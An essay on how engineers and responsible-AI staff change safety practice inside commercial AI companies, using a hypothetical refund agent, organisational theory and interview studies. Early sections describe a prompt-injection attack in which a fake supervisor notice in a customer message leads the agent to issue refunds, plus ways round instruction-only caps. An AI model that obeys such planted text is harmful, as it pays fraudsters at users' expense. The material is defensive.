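# How safety-minded engineers change practice from inside commercial AI companies

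## What an engineer in an AI company can decide

Most of the people who build AI products work for commercial companies, which exist to ship and sell products. Safety work inside such a company means keeping the product from harming its users or anyone else. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, a hiring tool might unfairly reject an applicant, or an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) might pay a fraudster. Some employees are assigned to find and reduce harms like these, and they are called responsible-AI staff here, whatever their titles. Most technical employees are instead rank-and-file engineers, meaning engineers or researchers with no authority over budgets, launches or company policy. How much one of these engineers can do for safety depends a good deal on which decisions they already make and who makes the rest.

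Suppose a firm that sells customer-service software to online shops is about to launch an agent that reads shoppers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Before launch, an engineer on the team wants to require human approval for any refund above $100. She also wants to test the agent against malicious instructions hidden in customer messages, an attack called prompt injection. A shopper might write an ordinary complaint and paste below it a fake system notice that a supervisor has approved refunds on the last ten orders. The language model inside the agent receives its own instructions and the shopper's message as one stream of text, so it may follow the fake notice. The test would send the agent a few hundred such messages and count the refunds it wrongly issues.

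The test measures how often an attacker succeeds, and the cap limits the loss when one does. But the cap only works if ordinary code outside the model enforces it when the refund request reaches the payment system. If the cap is written only in the model's instructions, the same attack could bypass it. The cap also needs a daily limit per customer, or the attacker can ask for $99 over and over.

### From proposal to launch

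GitLab's *AI Section Product Development Flow* is unusually explicit about who decides what. GitLab sells tools for writing and releasing software, and publishes the handbook its AI teams work from. Each team is a partnership of product management, engineering and design. The product manager owns the problem, the success criteria and the customer relationship. The engineering manager owns the delivery date and the technical architecture, and the designer owns the user experience.

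Someone senior to the engineer would probably decide whether to build a refund agent at all. Participants in *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how companies choose AI product ideas, described decisions about new AI products as hierarchical, but most had a say in incremental improvements to an existing application. Those from startups said that speed drove their choices, and that they sometimes had only a few days to produce a first version.

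Once the agent is on the plan, engineers can make their own requests. GitLab reserves 15% of each month's planned work for maintenance and for cleaning up old shortcuts in the code, and another 15% for gaps in design quality. Engineers and designers "own the input, not the roadmap", which stays with the product manager. Safety has no share of its own, so our engineer would have to get the cap in as a requirement of the feature, as maintenance, or as a bug. Filing it as a bug can help, because the most severe bugs have deadlines that apply whatever else the team has planned.

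The timing of a proposal also matters. At GitLab, work on each planned feature starts with a 30-minute design session, and the company wants engineers' input then rather than at the final review. Before the month starts, engineering commits to what it will ship and the product manager agrees to protect that scope. If someone first proposes a test suite after that, it counts as a change of scope, and the team documents the impact.

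The team then builds in small steps behind feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for only some users. Engineering helps approve work for the month's plan, but the product manager and the designer approve its release to customers. Decisions that are hard to reverse also go through a release review, a check that a product must pass before launch. If the decision involves legal, compliance or executive concerns, or affects many users, the required reviewers get three days to comment. The person responsible then ships. Any unresolved objections, including an engineer's, are recorded but don't stop the launch. How the team classifies the refund agent therefore matters a lot. Money paid to a fraudster is rarely recovered, and GitLab's rule is to use the longer review when in doubt.

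This is how one company means to work, and practice may well drift from it. Product managers in particular, whom engineers tend to see as the people they have to convince, seem to have less power than that implies. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards that leaders had set, and did not claim independent authority to stop a product on ethical grounds. One explained that promotions and rewards depend heavily on shipping. Only 14.2% of the survey respondents had done what our engineer is asking for, adversarial testing, which means attacking a product on purpose to see what it gets wrong. The odds of such testing were about 14 times higher where the company had a policy on generative AI, though the survey can't show that the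 policy caused the difference. A product manager who turns down the prompt-injection test may not be free to agree to it, and the person who could approve it might be an executive whom the engineer has never met.

### What engineers settle themselves

Everyone else on the team relies on engineers to judge what is feasible and what a change will cost, which gives engineers an informal veto. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, observe that features engineers judge costly often drop out of the plan without anyone formally deciding against them. Engineers can also use this knowledge to argue for a safeguard, because requirements get much more expensive to correct late in development and engineers are the ones who can estimate the difference.

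Then there are the small decisions that usually fall to whoever does the work. On the refund agent they would include:

- which test cases to write, and so which attacks anyone looks for
- the evaluation threshold, meaning the score below which a test counts as failed
- what the system logs, which determines whether anyone can later reconstruct a bad refund
- default settings, such as the size of the cap before a shop changes it
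- tool permissions: whether the agent can pay out money or only propose a refund
- the rollback plan for switching the agent off if it misbehaves
- comments on colleagues' code during review
- the documentation, including its list of known weaknesses

Product teams settle much of this locally. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, including engineers, who mostly build on other companies' models. They worked out their own criteria and measurements, and 12 of them began with what they called vibe checks, informally trying the system to see how it behaved. They had little support, and ten described having to champion evaluation inside the company to get it any priority. Some could not act on their results because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the system that fetched documents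 for it. The refund test's results are easier to act on because the money either went out or didn't, and the cap works without a diagnosis of the failure.

Restrictions on what an agent may do seem easy to justify. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 agent projects in depth and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use. The teams gave agents read-only access, copied the human user's permissions onto the agent, or, in products for outside customers, required a person's approval at critical steps. Of the surveyed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. A refund cap would look ordinary beside these limits, and the teams imposed them for reliability, which a commercial firm wants anyway. The prompt-injection test is harder to justify. Three-quarters of the 20 projects had no fixed set of test tasks with expected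 answers, and the interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security.

Managers, sales and legal staff, and executives decide launch dates, customers, contracts and headcount. In practice, some of the engineer's technical choices overlap with these decisions. The engineer edits the file that sets the refund cap, but a low cap sends more complaints to human staff, so the agent handles a smaller share alone and the shops save less on support. If the sales team has promised a customer a certain share, the cap becomes a commercial term, and the product manager will want to set it. Similarly, the engineer can write the test and choose its threshold, but can't decide whether a failing score delays the launch, because that is a decision about the launch date.

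### When AI writes the code

By 2026 many engineers had stopped writing most of their code by hand. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed professional engineers over time, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. The engineers had shifted their effort towards directing, checking and correcting what the AI produced.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made which decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The figures are rough because an AI model classified the decisions and not all the users were engineers, but the gap is wide.

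This matters because many of the small decisions in the list above are execution decisions. For example, when the payment system returns an error halfway through a refund, an engineer writing the code has to decide whether the agent should try again and risk paying twice, but one who skims that code in a long AI-written change may never notice the choice. On the other hand, an engineer can make the cap and the attack test requirements from the start, and the coding agent can produce both quickly. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving them out than it was, though engineers have probably also lost some of the leverage they had from estimating how much work a feature will take.

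Code review has become a bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. This should give careful reviewers more influence, if humans keep doing the reviewing. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and just 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Where no standard exists, an engineer who drafts a sensible one has a fair chance of seeing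 colleagues use it.

Engineers' opportunities to raise concerns are also changing. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers talked with colleagues less often and felt less in control of the code when they programmed with AI. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes a team that holds few product reviews and has largely replaced design documents with prototypes and discussion of the code. That team still wants human experts on legal risk and security-sensitive code, and a refund agent involves both.

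Some companies may limit what junior engineers can approve, though the best-known example is disputed. According to press reports in March 2026, Amazon began requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers after a series of outages. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

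### Ordinary firms and frontier developers

Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The maker of the refund agent is an ordinary commercial firm that rents its model from a company like Anthropic. This arrangement is usual. Of the 20 projects that Pan and colleagues examined, 17 used a closed model and 14 did no further training. An engineer in such a firm cannot retrain the model to resist hidden instructions, but can change the prompts, permissions, caps and tests around it. Engineers at frontier developers can work on the model itself. They may also have an in-house safety team and a published safety policy to cite to their managers.

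Automation has also gone further at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and that people review only a tiny fraction of what internal AI agents do. Senior staff still make consequential go/no-go decisions, including whether to launch.

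Most recent evidence about employees who press for safety comes from frontier developers, because these companies make public promises about safety and disputes over broken promises make the news. When an engineer at a mid-sized software firm loses an argument about a refund cap, there is no public record of it, and such firms rarely give researchers access. Lessons from frontier developers may not apply at these firms. Frontier researchers have had unusual bargaining power in the labour market, and appealing to the company's mission doesn't work where the mission is to sell customer-service software. The engineer at the ordinary firm does have one advantage, because refund fraud costs customers money and colleagues can care about that without a safety mission.

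### Six families of tactic, three measures of success

The things an engineer might do fall into six families:

- Better work within one's own task. The engineer builds the cap into the refund code, writes the test and asks nobody's permission.
- Issue selling, which means winning managers' attention and resources for a concern by how it is framed, timed and backed. The engineer brings the product manager an estimate of fraud losses before the month's scope closes.
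- Building shared tools and processes. The engineer turns the test into something every team can run, or adds it to the privacy review that every product already has to pass. Adding a check to an existing process in this way is called piggybacking.
- Collective action, such as a petition or a joint refusal to work on the launch.
- Disclosure outside the company, to a regulator or a journalist.
- Resignation, quiet or public.

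The list is ordered very roughly by how much the person involved gives up or risks, from least to most. Retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern, can range from lost projects to dismissal, and it is possible well before the bottom of the list.

Two measures help in judging whether a tactic worked. Adoption means that a safety practice becomes a routine part of how the company works. Product impact means that the company changes, delays or withdraws a product because of a safety practice or an objection. A company can easily have one without the other. It could run a prompt-injection test before every launch and launch regardless of the score, which is adoption without product impact. This is fairly common because staff hired to make AI products safer find it easier to get the company to measure a risk than to reduce it. Or a product manager might accept a safety limit on one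 product after a good argument and never ask for one on the next, which is product impact without adoption.

The third measure is whether the change lasts. The cap may last only until a large customer asks for automatic refunds up to $1,000, and the test may become outdated if the engineer moves to another team and nobody adds new attacks to it. Products built on rented models are also vulnerable because the model itself changes. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. An agent that passed the refund test in March could fail it in June with no change to the firm's own code, and the firm would find out only if someone were still running the test.

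## Theories of how employees change a company from below

Suppose the product manager turns down the prompt-injection test three weeks before the refund agent launches. The engineer could take the argument to someone more senior, look for another job, or say nothing and keep working. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and much of the later writing about employees who object to their employer's actions uses his terms.

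### Leave or speak up

Exit means leaving an organisation, or threatening to leave, because of what it does. Voice means staying and trying to change the organisation by speaking up, whether through a private word with a manager, an appeal to that manager's superiors or a public protest. Hirschman first applied these ideas to customers of a firm whose product is getting worse, then to members of organisations.

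Exit and voice can help or hinder each other. A manager listens more carefully to someone who might leave, but when leaving is easy, people may go without complaining. Those who care most about quality tend to leave first, though their complaints would have been the most effective. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railway kept performing badly even though trucks competed for its freight. He concluded that the customers with the most reason to complain had switched to trucks, and that the railway could do without them because it could draw on public money.

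Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, delays exit, which gives voice time to work. It can also trap an employee whose company's product harms the public. She would still have to live with the harm after leaving, so she may stay to prevent something worse, and leaving becomes harder to justify as things get worse. Hirschman also described how US officials who doubted the Vietnam War became tame dissenters. Their colleagues listened but discounted what they said because it was predictable.

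On this account, an engineer's objection should carry the most weight when she could realistically leave, would be hard to replace and doesn't threaten to quit over every disagreement. Resigning quietly should achieve very little, because the company loses a worker without learning why.

### When the company agrees and nothing changes

Managers may accept an objection and announce a new policy that they never apply to the product. Sociologists call this gap between stated policy and practice decoupling, and they also use the term for a gap between practice and results. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained why such gaps are common and why they last.

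Organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. They bring legitimacy and resources and help defend against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan's examples include safety and pollution, where organisations take on new professions and programmes as these develop.

General rules often fit particular jobs badly. Strict enforcement would harm the work, and close inspection would create a record of how far practice departs from policy. So managers inspect little, delegate to professionals and keep the goals vague. They count activities and avoid measuring results, as when a hospital reports how many patients it treated but not how many it cured. Staff sort out the practical problems informally, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. Meyer and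 Rowan call this the logic of confidence and good faith, and it can work without anyone lying.

The maker of the refund agent might adopt a policy of "appropriate adversarial testing before launch" because large customers ask for one. The sales team shows those customers the policy. Someone on the product team types in five hostile messages and marks the testing as done, and nobody asks to see the results.

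If Meyer and Rowan are right, an engineer will find it easier to get a policy, a committee or a training course than a measurement that somebody checks. Even a new safety hire is weak evidence of change, because Vo observes that employees in symbolic structures are visible signs that the organisation conforms. The engineer would do better to ask for things that are hard to fake, such as a cap that the payment code enforces or a test score that goes to the person who approves the launch.

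Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be stronger in some places than in others. Where buyers can easily judge what they are getting, organisations succeed by working efficiently, and managers watch the work more closely. On this account, refund controls should hold up fairly well, since shops notice when money goes missing. But when a hiring tool unfairly rejects applicants, they rarely learn why, and the employer who bought the tool may never find out. I expect empty policies mainly around harms like this, which the paying customer doesn't see.

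A company can also follow its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished this means-ends gap from the policy-practice gap described above, and argued that it had become the more common and more consequential of the two. Pressure for transparency makes it embarrassing for companies to ignore their own policies, so they comply even where nobody knows whether compliance helps. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, report that Bromley and Powell expected means-ends gaps where outcomes are hard to measure, where insiders champion an outside cause, and where outside demands are fragmented. Ali and colleagues judged AI ethics a likely place for such a gap.

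A means-ends gap could arise for the refund agent if the team kept running the same 300 hostile messages before every launch after attackers had started hiding instructions in photographs of damaged goods. The agent would always pass because the model's developer had trained it to resist those messages. Bromley and Powell expected companies in this position to become more complex internally, to reform themselves constantly and to divert resources from their core goals. The company might add a second review board and a longer form, which would take up time that engineers could have spent finding new attacks.

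Closing the policy-practice gap can widen the means-ends gap. Compliance with a rule to run exactly these 300 messages is easy to check because the messages never change, but that also makes the test go out of date. An engineer who wants the test to keep working should probably ask for a fixed minimum plus some time each month to add new attacks.

### Working with discretion and attention

Loose control also leaves employees room to do better than the policy requires. The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied the discretion of teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers have general or contradictory instructions and too many cases, and supervisors can't watch every encounter. They have to decide whom to help first and which rules to enforce, and their decisions add up to the policy the public gets. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat,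 Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) applies the idea to technology companies. It cites the case of an engineer who updates a ranking system to fit a new content policy. Where the policy is unclear, the engineer's interpretation determines what the system does.

This supports the refund engineer's least dramatic tactic, using the test cases, logs and permissions she already controls. But Lipsky's workers also used their discretion to cope. They took shortcuts and favoured clients who were easy to help, and an engineer with three weeks left may write only the quickest tests. Her discretion also differs from that of a welfare worker, who can bend a rule for one person in private, because her cap applies to every refund and colleagues can read it in a file and reverse it.

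An engineer needs a manager's attention for decisions she can't make herself. Dutton and Ashford (1993), who set out the theory of issue selling, treated top managers' attention as a scarce resource that issues compete for. The seller chooses how to package the issue, whom to involve and whether to raise it privately or publicly. She also has to manage the impression she makes, because a badly received issue can damage her standing.

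The theory only partly fits rank-and-file engineers. Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, a summary of the 1993 paper, describes the theory as a set of testable propositions, rather than findings, about middle managers two or three levels below the chief executive. An engineer usually has to convince a manager, who then has to sell the issue further up, and the case may weaken at each step.

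Two later studies also looked at managers. In 1997 Dutton, Ashford and colleagues reported that middle managers judge whether the setting is favourable before they raise an issue, and most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as good signs. So silence on a team may mean only that people have judged the moment to be bad. *Issue Selling in the Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a 2001 study in which researchers asked 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital to recount their attempts to raise issues. The managers stressed packaging, timing and involving other people. Their accounts show what managers believe works, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether it does.

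By this reasoning, the engineer should present her estimate of fraud losses with a customer support colleague who has handled fraudulent refunds. Experiments can test whether a business case works better than a moral one.

### Keeping the job and the dissent

An engineer who presents the cap as fraud prevention may care about more than fraud. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) studied "tempered radicals", people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause that conflicts with its dominant culture. Their methods are moderate, and the experience of holding both commitments can toughen them, as heating and cooling toughens steel.

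Meyerson and Scully recommended small wins, because a limited change needs little permission, reveals who is sympathetic and does little damage if it fails. They also advised tempered radicals to keep up ties with people outside the organisation who share the cause. Without those ties, someone who spends years putting her concerns in the company's language may come to see them the company's way. She may also put off awkward requests until she is senior enough to make them safely, and by then no longer want to make them. Colleagues on either side may see her as a hypocrite. On this view, the engineer should start with a cap on one product, then suggest it for the next, and stay in touch with security researchers elsewhere.

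Small wins don't automatically become company practice. The sociologist Paul DiMaggio (1988) argued that new practices become established when organised actors with sufficient resources see in them a way to advance interests they value highly. Researchers call such actors institutional entrepreneurs. Ali and colleagues explain that these entrepreneurs have to break with the existing way of doing things and then get other people to treat the alternative as normal. An important step is to describe a general failing and justify a general remedy. For example, an engineer whose team's refund agent failed 12 tests could describe the problem as "We launch agents that can spend money without checking whether strangers can give them orders." Described this way, the problem and its remedy concern every team.

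DiMaggio's conditions are hard for a lone engineer to meet, since one person is not an organised group and has few resources. The theory therefore implies that it is better to build a coalition first and fit the new practice into rules the company already follows, for example by adding it to an existing privacy review. It also offers the clearest account of whether a change will last, which is that a practice is secure once colleagues take it for granted and the engineer no longer has to defend it.

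### One person's calculation, and a group's

None of this settles whether speaking up is worth the risk to the person who does it. A simple condition is that the chance of success times the benefit must exceed the expected cost:

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking up changes the outcome, and *B* is what the change is worth to the speaker, including what she would give up to protect other people. *C* is the chance of retaliation times the loss it would cause, plus the time and trouble of objecting. The invented figures below illustrate the condition. They compare an engineer who alone asks an executive to delay the launch with the same engineer signing a joint request with nine others.

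| | Alone | One of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the executive agrees | 10% | 40% |
| Value of the delay to her | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit | $500 | $2,000 |
| Chance of losing her job | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss if that happens | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Time and trouble | $100 | $100 |
| Expected cost | $1,100 | $350 |

An engineer who would keep quiet on her own may find a request worth making in a group of ten, mainly because ten people are harder to ignore or punish. The group can also ask for more, such as a test on every agent the firm makes, though its members may have to weaken the demand to agree on it. Acting together does not always reduce the risk, because a manager who would forgive a private objection may treat a joint letter as a challenge, and the person who organised it is the obvious target.

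In the second column, her decision depends on how much her own signature adds. If the other nine would go ahead without her and have a 38% chance, her signature adds two percentage points, which is worth $100 to her but costs her $350. She would do better to let the others sign and share the benefit, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody signs.

### How a petition stops at one name

People often decide whether to join a collective action after seeing how many others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for them. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to a petition.

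In a hypothetical firm of 100 people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs unprompted. The person with threshold 1 sees that name and signs, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have signed.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the petition ends with one signature. The first person still signs, but nobody now has a threshold of 1. The two people with a threshold of 2 see only one name, so they don't sign, and neither does anyone else. The two workforces differ only by one step in one person's threshold, but an executive might conclude that the first firm is full of activists and the second has a single eccentric.

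The example is deliberately fragile, but Granovetter found similar jumps with more realistic thresholds. Suppose the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they cluster closely around the average, only a handful of people ever act. As the standard deviation (a measure of spread) increases, that number rises gradually to about six. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12, nearly everyone joins, although the average threshold is still 25. A short list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that few employees are worried.

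Organisers can change the result by keeping names secret until a minimum number of people have signed. In the firm where the petition stalled, a minimum of three would be enough. The person with threshold 0 signs. Both people with a threshold of 2 can also sign safely, because their names will appear only if at least two others appear with them. That makes three, so the organisers publish the petition, the person with threshold 3 joins, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 have signed. A minimum of 50 also works, because the 50 people with thresholds below 50 can sign in secret and everyone else then follows.

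In general, the letter comes out if the number of people with thresholds below the minimum is at least as large as the minimum itself. Setting the minimum too high can therefore keep the letter secret for good. If 40 of the 100 would never sign, a minimum of 70 cannot be reached, although a minimum of 50 would have been.

Requiring a minimum number of signatures also reduces the temptation to leave signing to others. If a letter needs ten names and has nine, the tenth signature raises the chance of success from zero to 40% in the illustration above, which is worth $2,000 to the engineer. But signers have to trust whoever holds the list, and the organisers are unprotected while they collect names. At a firm with a dozen engineers, managers could probably guess who signed anyway.

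### Where the theories disagree

The hardest disagreement is over whether the option to leave helps or hinders change from below, and Hirschman's own argument supports both sides. If the engineer has another job offer that cuts her loss from dismissal to $10,000, the expected cost of objecting alone falls from $1,100 to $300. That is below the expected benefit of $500, so she speaks up. But the same offer makes it easy for her to leave without objecting. In Granovetter's original firm, if the person with threshold 0 leaves, the other 99 wait for one another and nobody signs.

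A credible threat to leave probably strengthens an employee's voice when the employee is hard to replace and states the objection before going. Employees' voice weakens when the most concerned staff leave quietly, or when managers are glad to see them go. The threat is therefore more useful to a sought-after researcher at a frontier developer than to most engineers at an ordinary firm, although a small company could struggle to replace the only engineer who understands its payment code.

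The theories also conflict over language. Dutton and Ashford's approach favours presenting a concern in terms that managers already care about, while Meyerson and Scully warn that adopting those terms can change the person who uses them. This hardly matters for a refund cap, because the business case and the safety case coincide. But there may be no business case against a hiring tool that is unfair and profitable, and an engineer who has only ever argued from cost will then have no argument to make.

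There is a similar dispute about whether a policy on paper is worth winning. Meyer and Rowan give good reasons to think that such a policy may satisfy outsiders and relieve the pressure for anything more. But they also thought that public displays of commitment bind people to make things work behind the scenes. Ali and colleagues describe institutional entrepreneurs as people who can bring policy and practice back together. Even an empty policy gives an engineer something to quote to her manager. I think a policy is worth having if it names something that she or a customer can check.

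The discretion Lipsky describes and the small wins Meyerson and Scully describe work partly because few people notice them, while Granovetter's model depends on people seeing one another act. An engineer who quietly fixes her own product avoids a confrontation and may well prevent some fraud. But a colleague on the next team, who would have objected if one other person had, never learns that anyone else was worried.

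## Interviews with staff hired to make AI products safer

Companies pay responsible-AI staff to reduce harm, so unlike an engineer who wants to add a refund cap, they don't have to justify the time they spend on this work. Their experience shows how much a formal mandate helps. Much of what researchers know about changing AI products from inside a company comes from interviews with them and their colleagues.

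*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Twenty-eight used surveys and 26 used workshops, sometimes alongside interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

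That much agreement is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't amount to 120 separate measurements, and several papers may cover the same company. The five interview studies discussed below all recruited partly through recommendations from earlier participants, so some people may appear in more than one. The way researchers framed the interviews may also have influenced the answers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues told people that they wanted to hear about organisational barriers, and participants mostly described barriers. The researchers also had to contact more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and nobody knows whether their experiences were better or worse than those of the people interviewed.

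Interviews are good at showing how things happen. A participant can describe what she asked for, whom she asked and what they replied, and if people at unconnected companies describe the same sequence, the mechanism is probably real. But interviews rarely show what caused a result. A team that fixed a problem after a specialist presented it as a quality defect might have fixed it anyway. Often the specialist doesn't know what the team decided. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could talk at length about measuring problems, but many admitted they knew little about what product teams did with the results.

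Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues see a clear shift after about 2022, from improvised work by individual advocates to dedicated jobs and standard procedures, but they mostly compare different people at different companies. One exception is Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. In the second interviews, the practitioners thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This is decent evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence that products did.

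Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants, and the review calls for research on generative AI and research inside frontier developers. The evidence therefore comes mainly from companies with ordinary commercial aims. That makes it easier to apply to a firm that sells customer-service software, although such a firm may have no responsible-AI staff.

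### From volunteers to compulsory reviews

In late 2019 much of this work was unpaid. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, 11 of whom did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Just over half worked alone. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

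Most of these organisations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. One collected screenshots of bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. A few organisations had gone further, and their staff said it helped to have internal review boards and ways to take problems to management and hold teams to their promises. Most participants hoped that every new feature would be reviewed before release. At a workshop on the early results, several groups also wanted people at many levels of the company to have a veto that no other consideration could override.

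By 2023, parts of this wish list existed, though not the veto. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their 26 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies. Five had at least 80,000 employees and none had fewer than 300. Most participants were engineers or product and project managers, and their accounts suggest that safety practices become routine in a fairly consistent way.

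Ethics teams generally owned no product, so they began by looking for a product team that would work with them. No rule required product teams to tell them about upcoming products, so they got to know people on those teams. Some ran workshops on fairness measures or on well-known failures at other companies. The product teams that cooperated often had someone who already cared about the subject and had time to help. This is a poor way to choose which products to inspect, since the team with the riskiest product may be too busy to cooperate.

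Once hired, the staff looked for work that would show results quickly. They favoured products with many users and models whose output feeds many other systems, because one improvement affects a lot of people. They also took on easy fixes in neglected products, where a failed experiment does little damage. Good results helped them win resources and work with more teams.

Staff couldn't rely on goodwill from product teams that had other goals, so they tried to formalize their relationship with those teams. They assigned a contact person to each product team, wrote working agreements and set shared performance targets. Shared safety targets give product managers a reason to answer messages about safety, because their own results then depend on it.

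Launch reviews were optional at first, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to come. Later, with support from leadership, they became compulsory. The optional period gave staff time to work out good procedures while product teams got used to the idea. The same participant described the finished review as just one more step in a release, alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews.

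This is an example of piggybacking. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Ahlawat and colleagues, identified it alongside bridging, in which responsible-AI staff use training and documents to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams. Piggybacking depends less than bridging on product teams' willingness to learn, because they already attend the review and can't easily skip it.

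The existing process can be a technical change instead of a review. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, in industries from healthcare to manufacturing, about what had made their companies take responsible AI more seriously. One interviewee had made an improvement while the company was moving to new hardware and had to change the system anyway.

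The maker of the refund agent could add a question to its security review about whether text written by a stranger can cause the product to spend money. But a reviewer without the right expertise may accept any answer. Participants in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also doubted that a checklist would correct much by itself, but they thought it could bring a product to the attention of an expert who would.

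Reviews also depend on knowing which models the company has. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, records were usually poor or missing, and sometimes nobody understood a whole model because the original developers had left. Staff therefore built inventories that listed each model's data, uses and owner. One participant began an organisation-wide risk assessment by surveying the people responsible for the models. Product teams rarely make time for this dull work, and an engineer could start a small version for her own department with little opposition.

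The most thorough kind of adoption involved A/B testing, in which a company shows a change to some users but not others and compares the results, typically clicks or revenue. Staff would try out a measure of fairness or toxicity on one product, check that it worked, turn it into a reusable tool and build it into the company's A/B-testing platform. Engineers who tested a change then automatically saw the fairness or toxicity result beside the business results.

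The measures had to be simple enough for a busy engineer to read. A global company may have hundreds of groups of users to compare, so one team considered reporting only how much results varied between groups and which groups' results were far from the rest. Many companies lacked demographic data, so some staff used language, region or postcode as a substitute, and one team tried to reduce differences between individual users without sorting them into groups.

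Compulsory reviews need the backing of senior leaders because they change the work of many departments. If a product team is willing, responsible-AI staff can often build and test a tool without asking anybody higher up, and an engineer probably can too. A reusable prompt-injection test is therefore a more realistic first project for her than a new review board.

These practices seem to have spread since the interviews. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some developers now routinely test for fairness and companies have replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory checklists and internal audits. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. But staff still complain that standards differ between teams, that nobody clearly owns the documents, and that models change faster than anyone can document them.

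### Why measuring a risk often fails to fix it

One participant, whose team had put a fairness measure into its company's A/B-testing platform, told Ahlawat and colleagues that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Responsible-AI staff commonly had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them.

A measurement requires little from a product team, but a fix may delay the product, remove a feature or reduce revenue, so the argument usually starts after the results come in. An applied scientist joined the work on a major launch three months before the release date, and the company told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

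Formal procedures still helped. At companies with established reviews, staff could require the most important changes before release and schedule slower ones for later versions. Sometimes they got a compromise. The same scientist's ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature because it thought it was too exciting to cut, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

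Some of the failures are due to timing. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 21 interviews with people in or close to responsible AI and four with people who worked on machine learning without that focus. The first barrier it describes is product launches. Product teams were mostly friendly, but they resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. Staff had better experiences when teams consulted them during product design, but more often teams came to them with a trained model and a launch date.

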